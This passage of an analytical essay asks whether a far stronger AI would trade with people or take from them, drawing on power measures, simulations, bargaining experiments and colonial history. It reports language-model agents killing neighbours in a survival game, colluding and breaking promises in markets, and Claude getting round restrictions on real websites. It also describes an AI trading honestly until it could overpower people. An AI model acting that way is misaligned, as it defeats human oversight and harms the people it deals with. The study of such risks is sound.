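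Another weakness of empowerment is that it counts influence over things nobody cares about. Suppose a hospital patient can have one of two control panels. One has four buttons, which fetch food, water, a nurse or a telephone. The other changes the wallpaper on a screen to any of 1,024 designs. The first gives her two bits of empowerment and the second ten, so an assistant trained to maximise empowerment would install the second. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this kind of mistake is possible. They compare empowerment with a measure built from the chance that a person would reach each of her possible goals if she tried. Empowerment limits how high that measure can go, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can reach any goal. Shops run by AI might likewise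 offer people far more products while those people lost the ability to own land or change a law.

### When one side's gain must be the other's loss

Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it from someone else. Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, found an answer for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. A player's POWER is the best average reward the player could get, given how the others actually play. He proved that

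total POWER of all players ≥ c

and that the two are equal only when every player is already making the best reply to the others.

In chess, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two players' payoffs always add up to 0, so c is 0. When two beginners play, a perfect player could take over either side and win, so each side has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. As the players improve, they make fewer mistakes to exploit, and the total falls to 0. The theorem suggests that some of the options people now have depend on others' mistakes. For example, an amateur investor can sometimes buy an underpriced share because nobody else has noticed it, and faster AI traders would remove that chance without taking anything she owned.

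Both sides can gain from trade, so only the division of the gains is constant-sum. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places constant-sum games and games in which everyone has the same goal at opposite ends of a scale from opposed to identical interests. Tarsney gives an example near the identical end. Several people are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that she would accept any topping another suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

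Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a case between these extremes, in which a human and an AI with unrelated goals moved around a 31-cell maze. The human learned the best way to pursue each of many goals as if no AI had yet been built. The AI then learned its best moves against the human, who could no longer adapt. The experimenters calculated both sides' POWER at every pair of positions, then the correlation between the two across all pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that positions better for one were always better for the other, and −1 that they were always worse.

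| | Both can stand in the same cell | Each can block the other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (δ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (δ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The two sides' POWER was negatively correlated in all four cases, although neither side wanted to harm the other. Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options by standing next to each other and so did better apart, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor that the AI could seal off, and the human's POWER was low there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once δ rose above about 0.9. On a smaller, nine-cell grid, the two sides' POWER stayed negatively correlated until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

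The set-up favours conflict because each agent's goals depend on the positions of both, so the AI can spoil the human's plans just by moving. The human never learns to respond, and neither side has anything to sell. The simulations show that unrelated goals can be enough for one agent's gain in options to reduce the other's, but they don't show that trade would fail to prevent this.

### Assistants that help one person at another's cost

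Many trades affect people who aren't party to them. For example, a manager buys an AI scheduling assistant that books the best meeting rooms weeks ahead, and her colleagues can no longer find anywhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and test the general problem in simulations where a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They train the assistant to help the user, then measure how much the bystander's moves affect what happens three steps later, compared with when the assistant acts at random.

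One kind of training rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment, and the other rewarded it for working out the user's goal and helping with it. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
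| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her didn't help the user. When the goal-trained assistant could freeze her, it did so repeatedly whenever she moved near the user. The experimenters suspect it treated her movements as noise. The other assistant expected her to move at random and planned around her, so it had less reason to stop her.

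More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. But the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which may free a trapped person by luck. If the trained assistant leaves her trapped, that counts as a loss, even though it did nothing to her.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The bystander depended on the trainers to include her in the reward, and in a trade between an AI and its customer, neither side has to consider anyone else.

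*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AIs softly maximise a combined measure of everyone's power, meaning that they favour the actions that score best without single-mindedly pursuing the top score. This might protect people from an AI designed this way, but an indifferent agent would have no reason to adopt the proposal.

### Trades that everyone accepts

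A high bidder can shrink a third party's options without dealing with her. Suppose a town has ten flats, with monthly rents from £600 to £1,500 in steps of £100. A teacher who can pay £1,300 can choose from eight. An AI company then rents buildings for its machines, and rents double. The teacher's budget rises to £1,430, but she can afford only two flats. If each flat has a random score for how well it suits her, her POWER falls from 8/9 to 2/3.

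The landlords gain what the tenants lose, but that does not help a teacher who owns nothing, like the landless worker in the previous section's example. Her real income has fallen, since her pay rose by less than her rent. Careful income statistics would therefore show this harm, but they may not show other kinds.

For example, a farmer can sell her grain to any of three mills for £100 a tonne. An AI company opens a fourth and pays £120. All the farmers switch, and the old mills close. Two years later, the company cuts its price to £70. Each contract the farmer signed left her with more income than refusing it would have, and her measured income rose while her outside option disappeared. Even if she had foreseen this, she couldn't have prevented it, because her grain alone would not have kept a mill open. A new mill could offer £90, but nobody would open one if they expected the AI company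 to return to £120 until the new mill went bankrupt.

Skills can disappear in the same way. Suppose a town spends £2 million a year on running its waterworks, and an AI offers to do it for £1 million. The town accepts and spends the savings on a library. Twenty years later, the engineers have retired and nobody in the town knows how to run the plant. The AI can then raise its price well above £2 million before it would be cheaper for the town to start running the plant itself again.

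Whether the town has lost options depends on what one assumes the AI will do. Stavrianos's version of POWER takes the other players' behaviour as given, so the town's POWER is higher than before while the AI keeps supplying cheap water. If the AI refused to supply it, the town would be much worse off than if it had kept its engineers. Turner wrote that he first thought of power as what a player can achieve against the best efforts of everyone else, then decided that this wasn't quite right, but it is still the better measure for dependence. Yang and colleagues make the related point that people may still be able to reach an outcome only because somebody else brings it about, in which case they have lost their own influence over it.

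The town could protect itself by keeping a few engineers in practice. If this cost £200,000 a year, the town would still save £800,000. So trade need not create dependence, but the town would have to keep funding the engineers in each annual budget, even when they appear to do nothing.

Political influence is harder to protect in this way because it depends on each person's share of the total. A resident who gives £100 to a local campaign that raises £10,000 provides 1 per cent of the money. If trade with AIs makes her three times richer, she might give £300, but if companies run by AI give £1 million, her share falls to about 0.03 per cent. She still has her vote, and a limit on donations would restore much of her influence, but it would have to come before the companies had enough influence to prevent it.

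### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues combined such losses into a single argument. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" to contrast this process with a sudden loss of human control. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever attacked them or made a sudden leap in ability, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

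The argument starts from the fact that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI does a job better or more cheaply, the employer replaces a person. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but it leaves the institution with a little less reason to consider what people want. The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer workers may use their profits to influence the law, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more workers. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process because they can no longer withhold anything that institutions need.

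*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people were losing control. The assumption is questionable because AI needs chip factories, power stations and stable governments, and institutions that served people badly might also fail to keep these running. Progress might then slow before people had lost everything, though a collapse would hardly be better for them.

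A second objection is that people would notice and respond. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real bystanders, unlike those in their study, may adapt if an assistant keeps disempowering them. Towns can keep their engineers, and competition authorities can stop one company from buying every mill. The argument that trade narrows options is strongest where each person gains by accepting the trade and only joint action would prevent the loss, as with the farmers. It is weaker where one buyer can afford to keep an alternative, as with the town. Nobody has yet measured how much of the economy resembles each case, so the mechanism is real, but how far it would go is unknown.

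### Whether options can be ranked

A fisherman who sells his boat can open a café or move abroad, but he can no longer fish. Whether he has more options than before may depend on his goals, and Tarsney proves a version of this. He represents an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. In the simplest comparison, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. If Tarsney draws an agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome, the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position expands the choices in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

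Most real choices involve giving something up, so Tarsney asks whether a complete ranking of positions by power could still predict what agents would choose. He proves that none can, unless one knows more about their goals. His proof compares two positions, which can be illustrated with holiday tickets. A traveller will be sent to one of four places by lot. The first ticket lets her rule out one place and makes the other three equally likely. The second gives a place of her choice a one-in-two chance and each of the others a one-in-six chance. If she would enjoy every place but one, the first ticket guarantees a good holiday, while the second gives her a five-in-six chance. If she would enjoy only one place, the first gives her a one-in-three chance of going there and the second a one-in-two chance. She would choose the first ticket in one case and the second in the other, so ranking either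 ticket as more powerful would not predict both choices.

A trade clearly preserves people's options if they can still do everything they could do before. In Ricardo's example they could, since either country could stop trading and go back to making its own wine and cloth. The town without engineers can no longer do everything it could before. When people gain some options and lose others, the answer depends on which ones they care about. Likewise, whether POWER falls depends on which goals are averaged, and Turner and colleagues note that even a dead end scores highest if the only goal is to be there.

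Tarsney's result also limits what one can predict about a stronger agent. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things an agent might want, we may learn little about what an AI would do from knowing that power is useful. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is better than nearly every alternative for nearly every goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to risk a great deal. The superintelligence in the argument from trade may have such a chance. Tarsney does not argue that real AIs would have anything like random goals, and he leaves open whether designers could reliably remove the temptation.

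### More options, or more than others

An AI that wants paperclips needs steel, but having more steel than people do doesn't help it in itself. If it needed only more options in absolute terms, people could grow richer alongside it as long as there was enough for both. Other goals depend on outdoing someone else. A bidder at an auction needs more money than the other bidders, and an army needs to be stronger than its opponent.

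In the maze, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood as long as neither could block the other. The human's options still shrank as a side effect when the AI moved to a better position. Only when blocking was possible did the AI do best with the human in a place where it could trap her. This fits the idea that a dominant agent mostly wants more options for itself, and cares about other people's options where it can control them or where they can interfere with its own. The evidence is weak because the AI faced a human who couldn't learn.

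The distinction affects who would be in danger and when. While people can still switch an AI off or outvote it, the AI has a reason to reduce their options even if it needs none of their resources. Once they can't, that reason disappears, but the AI may still want their land, and so may rival AIs trying to outgrow one another. Rivalry would bring back the relative motive on a larger scale, because an AI that left people their farmland would fall behind one that took it.

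## Experiments in which people or AI models can trade or take

In the maze simulations, neither the human nor the AI had anything to sell. Economists and computer scientists have also run experiments in which people or AI models can produce, exchange or seize things, so that researchers can observe participants' choices instead of assuming them.

### When the poorer side fights harder

In 1991 the economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled two sides that each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and the fighting decides how they split it. He found that the poorer side may put more into fighting and end up closer to the richer side than it started, which he called the paradox of power. This happens because most of any extra unit the poorer side produces goes to the richer side, while an extra unit of fighting wins the poorer side a bigger share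 of what the richer side has produced.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox of power. But the same economists explain in *The Paradox of Power* (2008) that the richer side pulls further ahead if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in fighting wins a much larger share.

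A simple version of the model shows how much the result depends on the kind of fighting. The stronger side starts with 10 units and the weaker side with 1, and each chooses its best split given what the other does.

| How the fighting works | Stronger side ends with | Weaker side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No fighting, and each keeps what it makes | 10 | 1 |
| Shares are proportional to effort | 5.4 | 2.3 |
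| Shares depend on the fourth power of effort | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Shares are proportional, but the stronger side's effort counts 10,000 times as much | 9.9 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the weaker side spends everything on fighting and more than doubles what it had, entirely by taking. The two sides together end up with 7.7 units instead of 11. In the third row, the weaker side loses half of what it had.

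The experiments are good evidence that a poor opponent can be dangerous. But in the model, the two sides differ only in wealth and are equally good at fighting. A superintelligence would probably be much better at fighting too. In the last row, which models that case, it spends only 0.03 units on fighting and still gets almost everything.

### Property without police

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), people could specialise and exchange goods, and anyone could take anyone else's goods without a fight and at no cost. Respect for property still developed in some groups, when people organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. In some versions people could also choose private means of protection, but these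 made the outcome worse on average.

In a follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, people in five of six sessions invented a custom of letting each other take goods instead of giving them, and this "mutual taking" gradually crowded out theft. Simulations using software agents programmed to return favours and to improve their results step by step had not predicted this. The agents behaved like the people only once mutual taking was available to them.

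In another experiment, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), people could give, take or defend resources, and resisting a theft meant a loss for both sides. One person might have plenty while another had little, and later the reverse. Many tried to take at first, but over time they shifted to giving and receiving in turn, although the instructions had not suggested it.

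The effects of unenforced property rights can last, though. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough and colleagues gave people in three simulated villages a chance to import a good available only from abroad. Those who had lived with unenforced property rights were worse at building the personal ties that this trade needed.

These results support Hall's and Waser's view that taking becomes less attractive among people who will meet again. They apply only weakly to cases where one agent is far stronger than the others, because each person in these experiments needed the others and could rob them back. Thieves also had no machine that could make more from a victim's resources than the victim did, so R in the earlier rule was close to zero.

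### Artificial agents that can share or attack

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same choice with artificial agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two programs learned by trial and error to collect apples, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, and fired more often when apples were scarce. Programs with larger neural networks, which could learn more complicated strategies, also fired more. But in a second game, in which the programs played wolves that earned more by hunting together, larger networks led to more cooperation, so the effect of greater ability depended on what the game rewarded.

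*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a similar test with language models, which had already learned about conflict from human writing. Each model controlled an agent on a grid. The agent used energy whether it moved or stood still, gained 50 units from each food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions didn't tell the models to survive.

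When food was abundant, the agents often shared. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The table shows how often each model attacked or shared, and how often it attacked after the experimenters told it in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
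| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives little support to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Every figure is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so a rate of 50 per cent may mean three attacks. If one sentence can cut GPT-4o's rate from 83 to 17 per cent, the experiment partly measures how models react to wording.

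The agents in the test also had nothing to trade, because neither could produce anything. An agent gained 20 units by killing its neighbour and nothing by leaving it alive. An agent that cared only about living longer would have attacked every time, yet five of the eight models never did. Their restraint must have come from their training, because the situation gave them no reason for it, and an indifferent agent would lack it.

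In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave their agents work but no way to steal. Six identical agents, run by GPT or DeepSeek models, ran for up to 25 days. Each started with 38 units of energy and used three a day to stay in the game, plus a little for every call to its model. Three cybersecurity puzzles appeared each day, and an agent could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one.

In a trial world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but gave each other no energy. In 12 worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers, 34 of them to agents who lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. So the agents helped each other only when there was something to earn, although two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

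The agents started as equals, but an election could make one of them more powerful. In half of these worlds, the winner decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Winners who assigned the puzzles gave themselves more of them, and the agents became more unequal in both work and energy. But puzzles went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest period that any agent spent without work was a day and a half shorter on average. The other agents could vote the winner out, which people might be unable to do with a superintelligence.

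When the experimenters changed the rules so that running out of energy no longer mattered, transfers fell to one, from 41 in the comparable worlds. The agents still competed to control the puzzles, and they kept only nine of their 36 promises about sharing them.

A powerful agent does not always look after what it depends on. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes language-model agents that draw on a shared stock under a dominant agent. In one version, the dominant agent took only slightly more than its subordinates in runs where the stock lasted. In another version, which allowed misrepresentation, the stock often failed to last because of how the dominant agent behaved, even though the models reasoned accurately about each part of the task. Olson's settled bandit would have preserved the stock, so this result is a reason not to rely on an AI's self-interest to restrain it, though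 a more capable AI might be more consistent.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a simulation inspired by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Language-model agents began in anarchy, then agreed on a social contract, handed enforcement to an authority and reached a stable and prosperous state. Hobbes thought people had reason to make such a contract because even the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. That condition holds among agents of similar strength but might not hold between people and a superintelligence.

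### Negotiations between stronger and weaker models

In bargaining experiments, neither side can take from the other, so the results show only how the two sides divide the gains from a trade. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and houses with real retail prices. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest negotiators, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were among the weakest.

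The comparison covers 39 sales that every pairing completed. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The percentage effect on profit can be much larger. If a seller's goods cost £80 and would have sold for £100, a price 14 per cent lower reduces the profit from £20 to £6.

The weaker side usually still gained from the trade but sometimes lost. As a buyer, the smaller Qwen model went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, and as a seller it accepted less than the goods had cost in about 8 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. The law of comparative advantage assumes that each side would refuse such deals, but a poor enough negotiator may accept them without being forced to.

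Other studies directly measure how buyer and seller divide the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50 per cent of the surplus as a buyer, whatever the price range. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 17 per cent in the lowest price range and 30 per cent in the highest.

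But in the supply-chain negotiations described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a company that chose a more capable model as its buyer did not necessarily get more for itself, because more capable models tended to produce more balanced deals. The agents captured about 92 per cent of the available surplus before the researchers discounted for delay, but only 67 per cent afterwards.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that most models did not bargain according to the strength of their position. The experimenters gave some negotiators a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and others a bad alternative and a deadline. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and the models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. This looks more like a lack of skill than generosity, so a superintelligence that was the only buyer of people's work would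 probably notice its advantage.

Stronger models have also shown little sign so far of seeking out weaker ones to exploit. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models ran competing businesses and wrote to one another. The more capable models did not aim more of their misaligned messages at the less capable ones, and competition reduced the most capable models' profits the most. However, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) finds early evidence from several studies that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses out. The remedies it discusses include Krier's suggestion of a baseline service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Either could help people who had a capable agent on their side, but if one AI were far ahead of all the others, there would be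 no equal to match it with.

People could also lose if AIs on the other side of the market stopped competing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models, each told to maximise its own profit, divided markets between them without being told to. Only strict enforcement curbed this in those experiments. The paper adds that such studies often involve only two agents interacting in a fixed way. The experiments show that AIs can collude at customers' expense, but not how often they would do so in a large economy.

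### Agents in real markets and on real websites

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in real goods that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran in its San Francisco office. Each of 69 employees received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought an employee the same snowboard he already had.

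Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. The company also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer agreed to pay the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

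The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The ratings suggest that the weaker side still gained something, but also that customers might not push back against a stronger trader, since they can't punish or avoid a bad bargain they don't recognise. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

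The agents in the office market had no way to take anything, but Claude has sometimes had one on the open web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that was behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

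*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. This is the closest match to the choice between trading and taking. The agency still had its data afterwards, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the workarounds to be minimal. The company does not give the number of runs it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often Claude behaves this way. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring catches such actions.

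The workarounds show that an agent pursuing a task can treat someone's rule as one more obstacle, even when it gains little by breaking it. They don't show that Claude would dispossess anyone, and better training might remove the habit. The honest trading in the office is no better as evidence of how a much stronger agent would behave. While its chance of success was below the break-even point, an AI that meant to take everything once it could would trade as honestly as one that meant to keep trading. An experiment could tell them apart only by giving an AI a real chance of overpowering people.

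## The historical record: unequal peoples, forced labour and horses

People on both sides of the AI dispute cite how Europeans and Native Americans bargained and fought over a continent, with far more at stake than the few dollars or points in the experiments. One forum author wrote that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans because taking what they had was more profitable. A commenter objected that the fur and deerskin trades were large, that shell beads called wampum were legal money for a time in colonial Massachusetts, and that Native nations sold large parts of what is now the United States. The author replied that the trade was still small compared with the theft.

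Trading and taking went on together for about three centuries, but the balance between them varied because Europeans wanted different things in different places and the cost of fighting changed. The earlier rule predicts that the stronger side will trade where it wants what the weaker side produces (a high V), where it could do little with the weaker side's land (a low R), or where an attack would be expensive (a high C).

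### Furs from Hudson Bay

Eighteenth-century Europeans wore felt hats, and the best felt came from beaver. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis describe how the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered in 1670, built posts on the coast of what is now northern Canada and waited for Native traders to bring pelts. According to Commonplace's *Want good hat*, Native hunters were the only suppliers there, and distance kept the trade largely separate from the politics of the colonies to the south. Few settlers wanted the cold, remote land.

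The hunters gained from this trade. In 1740 they spent 44 per cent of their earnings at York Factory, the company's largest post, on equipment such as guns, ammunition and knives, and 9 per cent on household goods such as kettles and blankets. They bought less brandy than stories suggest, no more than ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region.

Hunters also got better prices when the company had a rival. An index of what they received for their furs at Fort Albany, another post, stood near 70 from 1713 to 1731, then rose to 81 in 1732, when a French trader, la Vérendrye, entered the area. Prices at York Factory jumped in 1738, when he set up a post inland from it. Beaver was also becoming more expensive in Europe, so competition explains only part of the rise. Hunters could hold out for a good price because at least three-quarters of their work still went into feeding and equipping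 themselves without the company.

Higher pelt prices led to overhunting. Hunters brought about 35,000 beaver pelts a year to York Factory in the 1720s but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s, and Carlos and Lewis estimate that the beaver population fell to about half the level that would have sustained the largest harvest. This happened without theft, because custom let outsiders kill another group's animals for food, though not for trade, so a hunter who spared a beaver one year could not count on finding it the next. The custom had protected people from starvation, but it discouraged conservation once pelts became valuable.

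Competition also ended in 1821, when the company merged with its main competitor. It was then the only buyer in the region until the late 1840s. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* adds that the company paid hunters in credit they could spend only at the post where they had sold their furs. It began paying them in cash in the late nineteenth century, when the railway was bringing rival traders closer.

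Still, in this case the weaker side survived and, for several decades, grew richer. The company had no cheaper way to get pelts, and it also relied on Native hunters for some of its food. An AI that could build its own trapping machines would have had much less reason to open a trading post.

### Land in the United States

Further south, settlers wanted the land itself, and the United States at first bought it. According to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022), the federal government had concluded by 1790 that purchase was cheaper than seizure. It had little money and no standing army, it feared an invasion from Canada, and Native fighters' bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war fought for a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements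 were worth, and that he would rather send soldiers against the intruders.

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) models the choice between fighting and negotiating. According to The American Conservative, that choice depends on the relative costs of the two. A fight is more likely when one side has better weapons, and a deal is more likely when land rights are clear and other tribes recognise them.

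The record of treaties and battles broadly fits the model. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?* puts the turning point at 1830, about ten years earlier.

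Cheaper fighting doesn't fully explain the change. Fearon's work on war suggests that a side growing weaker can accept worse terms instead of fighting, so the price of land should have fallen without more battles. Anderson and McChesney asked why warfare increased if both sides preferred to settle. Part of their answer is that the people who wanted the land stopped bearing the burden of the fighting. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send a standing army. This "shifted the cost of fighting to others", as Anderson and Peter Hill put it in a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation.

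Suppose a valley is worth $100,000 to a group of settlers, its owners would sell it for $60,000, and a war would cost $150,000. Settlers who had to pay for the war would buy the valley. If taxpayers elsewhere paid, the settlers would gain more by asking for the war, although the country as a whole would lose. Jefferson complained about this in 1792, but by the 1850s the settlers had more votes and the government had an army.

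Anderson estimated in a 1995 book that the Mexican War led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more, according to Birzer's (2017) review, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*. Anderson argued that officers and military officials could advance their careers and budgets by fighting. But the Mexican War also added a huge territory full of people who had never signed a treaty with the United States, and railways followed soon after the Civil War began. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of a standing army from the effect of having more land to fight over.

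Counting battles also makes the early decades look more voluntary than they were. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), a paper that builds on Anderson and McChesney's work, describes the government's relations with Native peoples as mainly exploitative and coercive, even when there was no war. In the 1830s, during or just after the supposedly peaceful period, the government expelled the Cherokee from Georgia under a treaty that a small group had signed and the Cherokee Nation rejected as invalid. Soldiers marched those who had not already left to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

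In most places, Native nations first ceded land before battles became more frequent. Carlos and colleagues examined 1,855 present-day counties where a Native nation first ceded land between 1790 and 1871, and nearly two-thirds of these first cessions had happened by the end of the 1830s. A nation was more likely to cede land in a given decade if settlers had moved into a neighbouring county, even in small numbers. An analysis of treaties found that their wording became steadily harsher over the century. So growing American strength worsened the terms of trade for decades before it ended trade.

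Napoleon sold the United States its claim to the Louisiana Territory in 1803 for $15 million, or about three cents an acre. In *Accounting for Conquest*, Lee (2017) points out that this bought mostly the exclusive right to acquire the land from the Native nations who lived there. He found that the United States paid those nations at least $2.6 billion between 1804 and 2012, or about $418 million in 1803 money. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) gives the area as 576 million acres, so the average payment was about 73 cents an acre in 1803 money. In 1820, the government's minimum price for land it sold to settlers was $1.25 an acre.

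Lee's total is much larger than earlier estimates. One of these, which the Independent Institute repeats, is that Native Americans had received some $800 million for all their land by the twentieth century. Lee traced that figure to Felix Cohen, a government lawyer who guessed it while campaigning for a commission to hear Native claims. Despite the larger total, Lee concludes that the United States drastically underpaid. Wood's 1992 thesis, *The elasticity of force*, attributes low prices to the government's superior military strength.

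The law also depressed land prices. From 1790, only the federal government could legally buy land from a Native nation, so sellers had no competing bidders, much like the hunters on Hudson Bay after 1821. Native nations had already lost the chance to play the French off against the British when France gave up its territory in 1763.

### Whether the land was worth more than the labour

Yudkowsky used this history against the hopeful argument, writing that Native Americans' "labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses this passage and replies that Europe could still have grown richer by trading, though perhaps not as rich as by taking the land.

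Comparing the Cherokee in Georgia with Native communities in Michigan supports Yudkowsky. The Cherokee farmed productively and had a surplus to sell, but their land was good for cotton, and prospectors found gold on part of it shortly before the expulsion. In Michigan, where the climate and soil were worse, the government also pressed Native communities to move west in the 1830s. Only 651 of about 8,000 people went, and by 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought back with their treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think that these communities resisted more successfully because fewer settlers wanted their land. In terms of the rule, Michigan's lower R protected people more than the Cherokees' higher V did.

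California shows how quickly R can rise. In 1851, after the gold rush began, more than 100 Native nations signed treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reservations contained gold and that the whole US Army couldn't have kept miners out once mining there became profitable.

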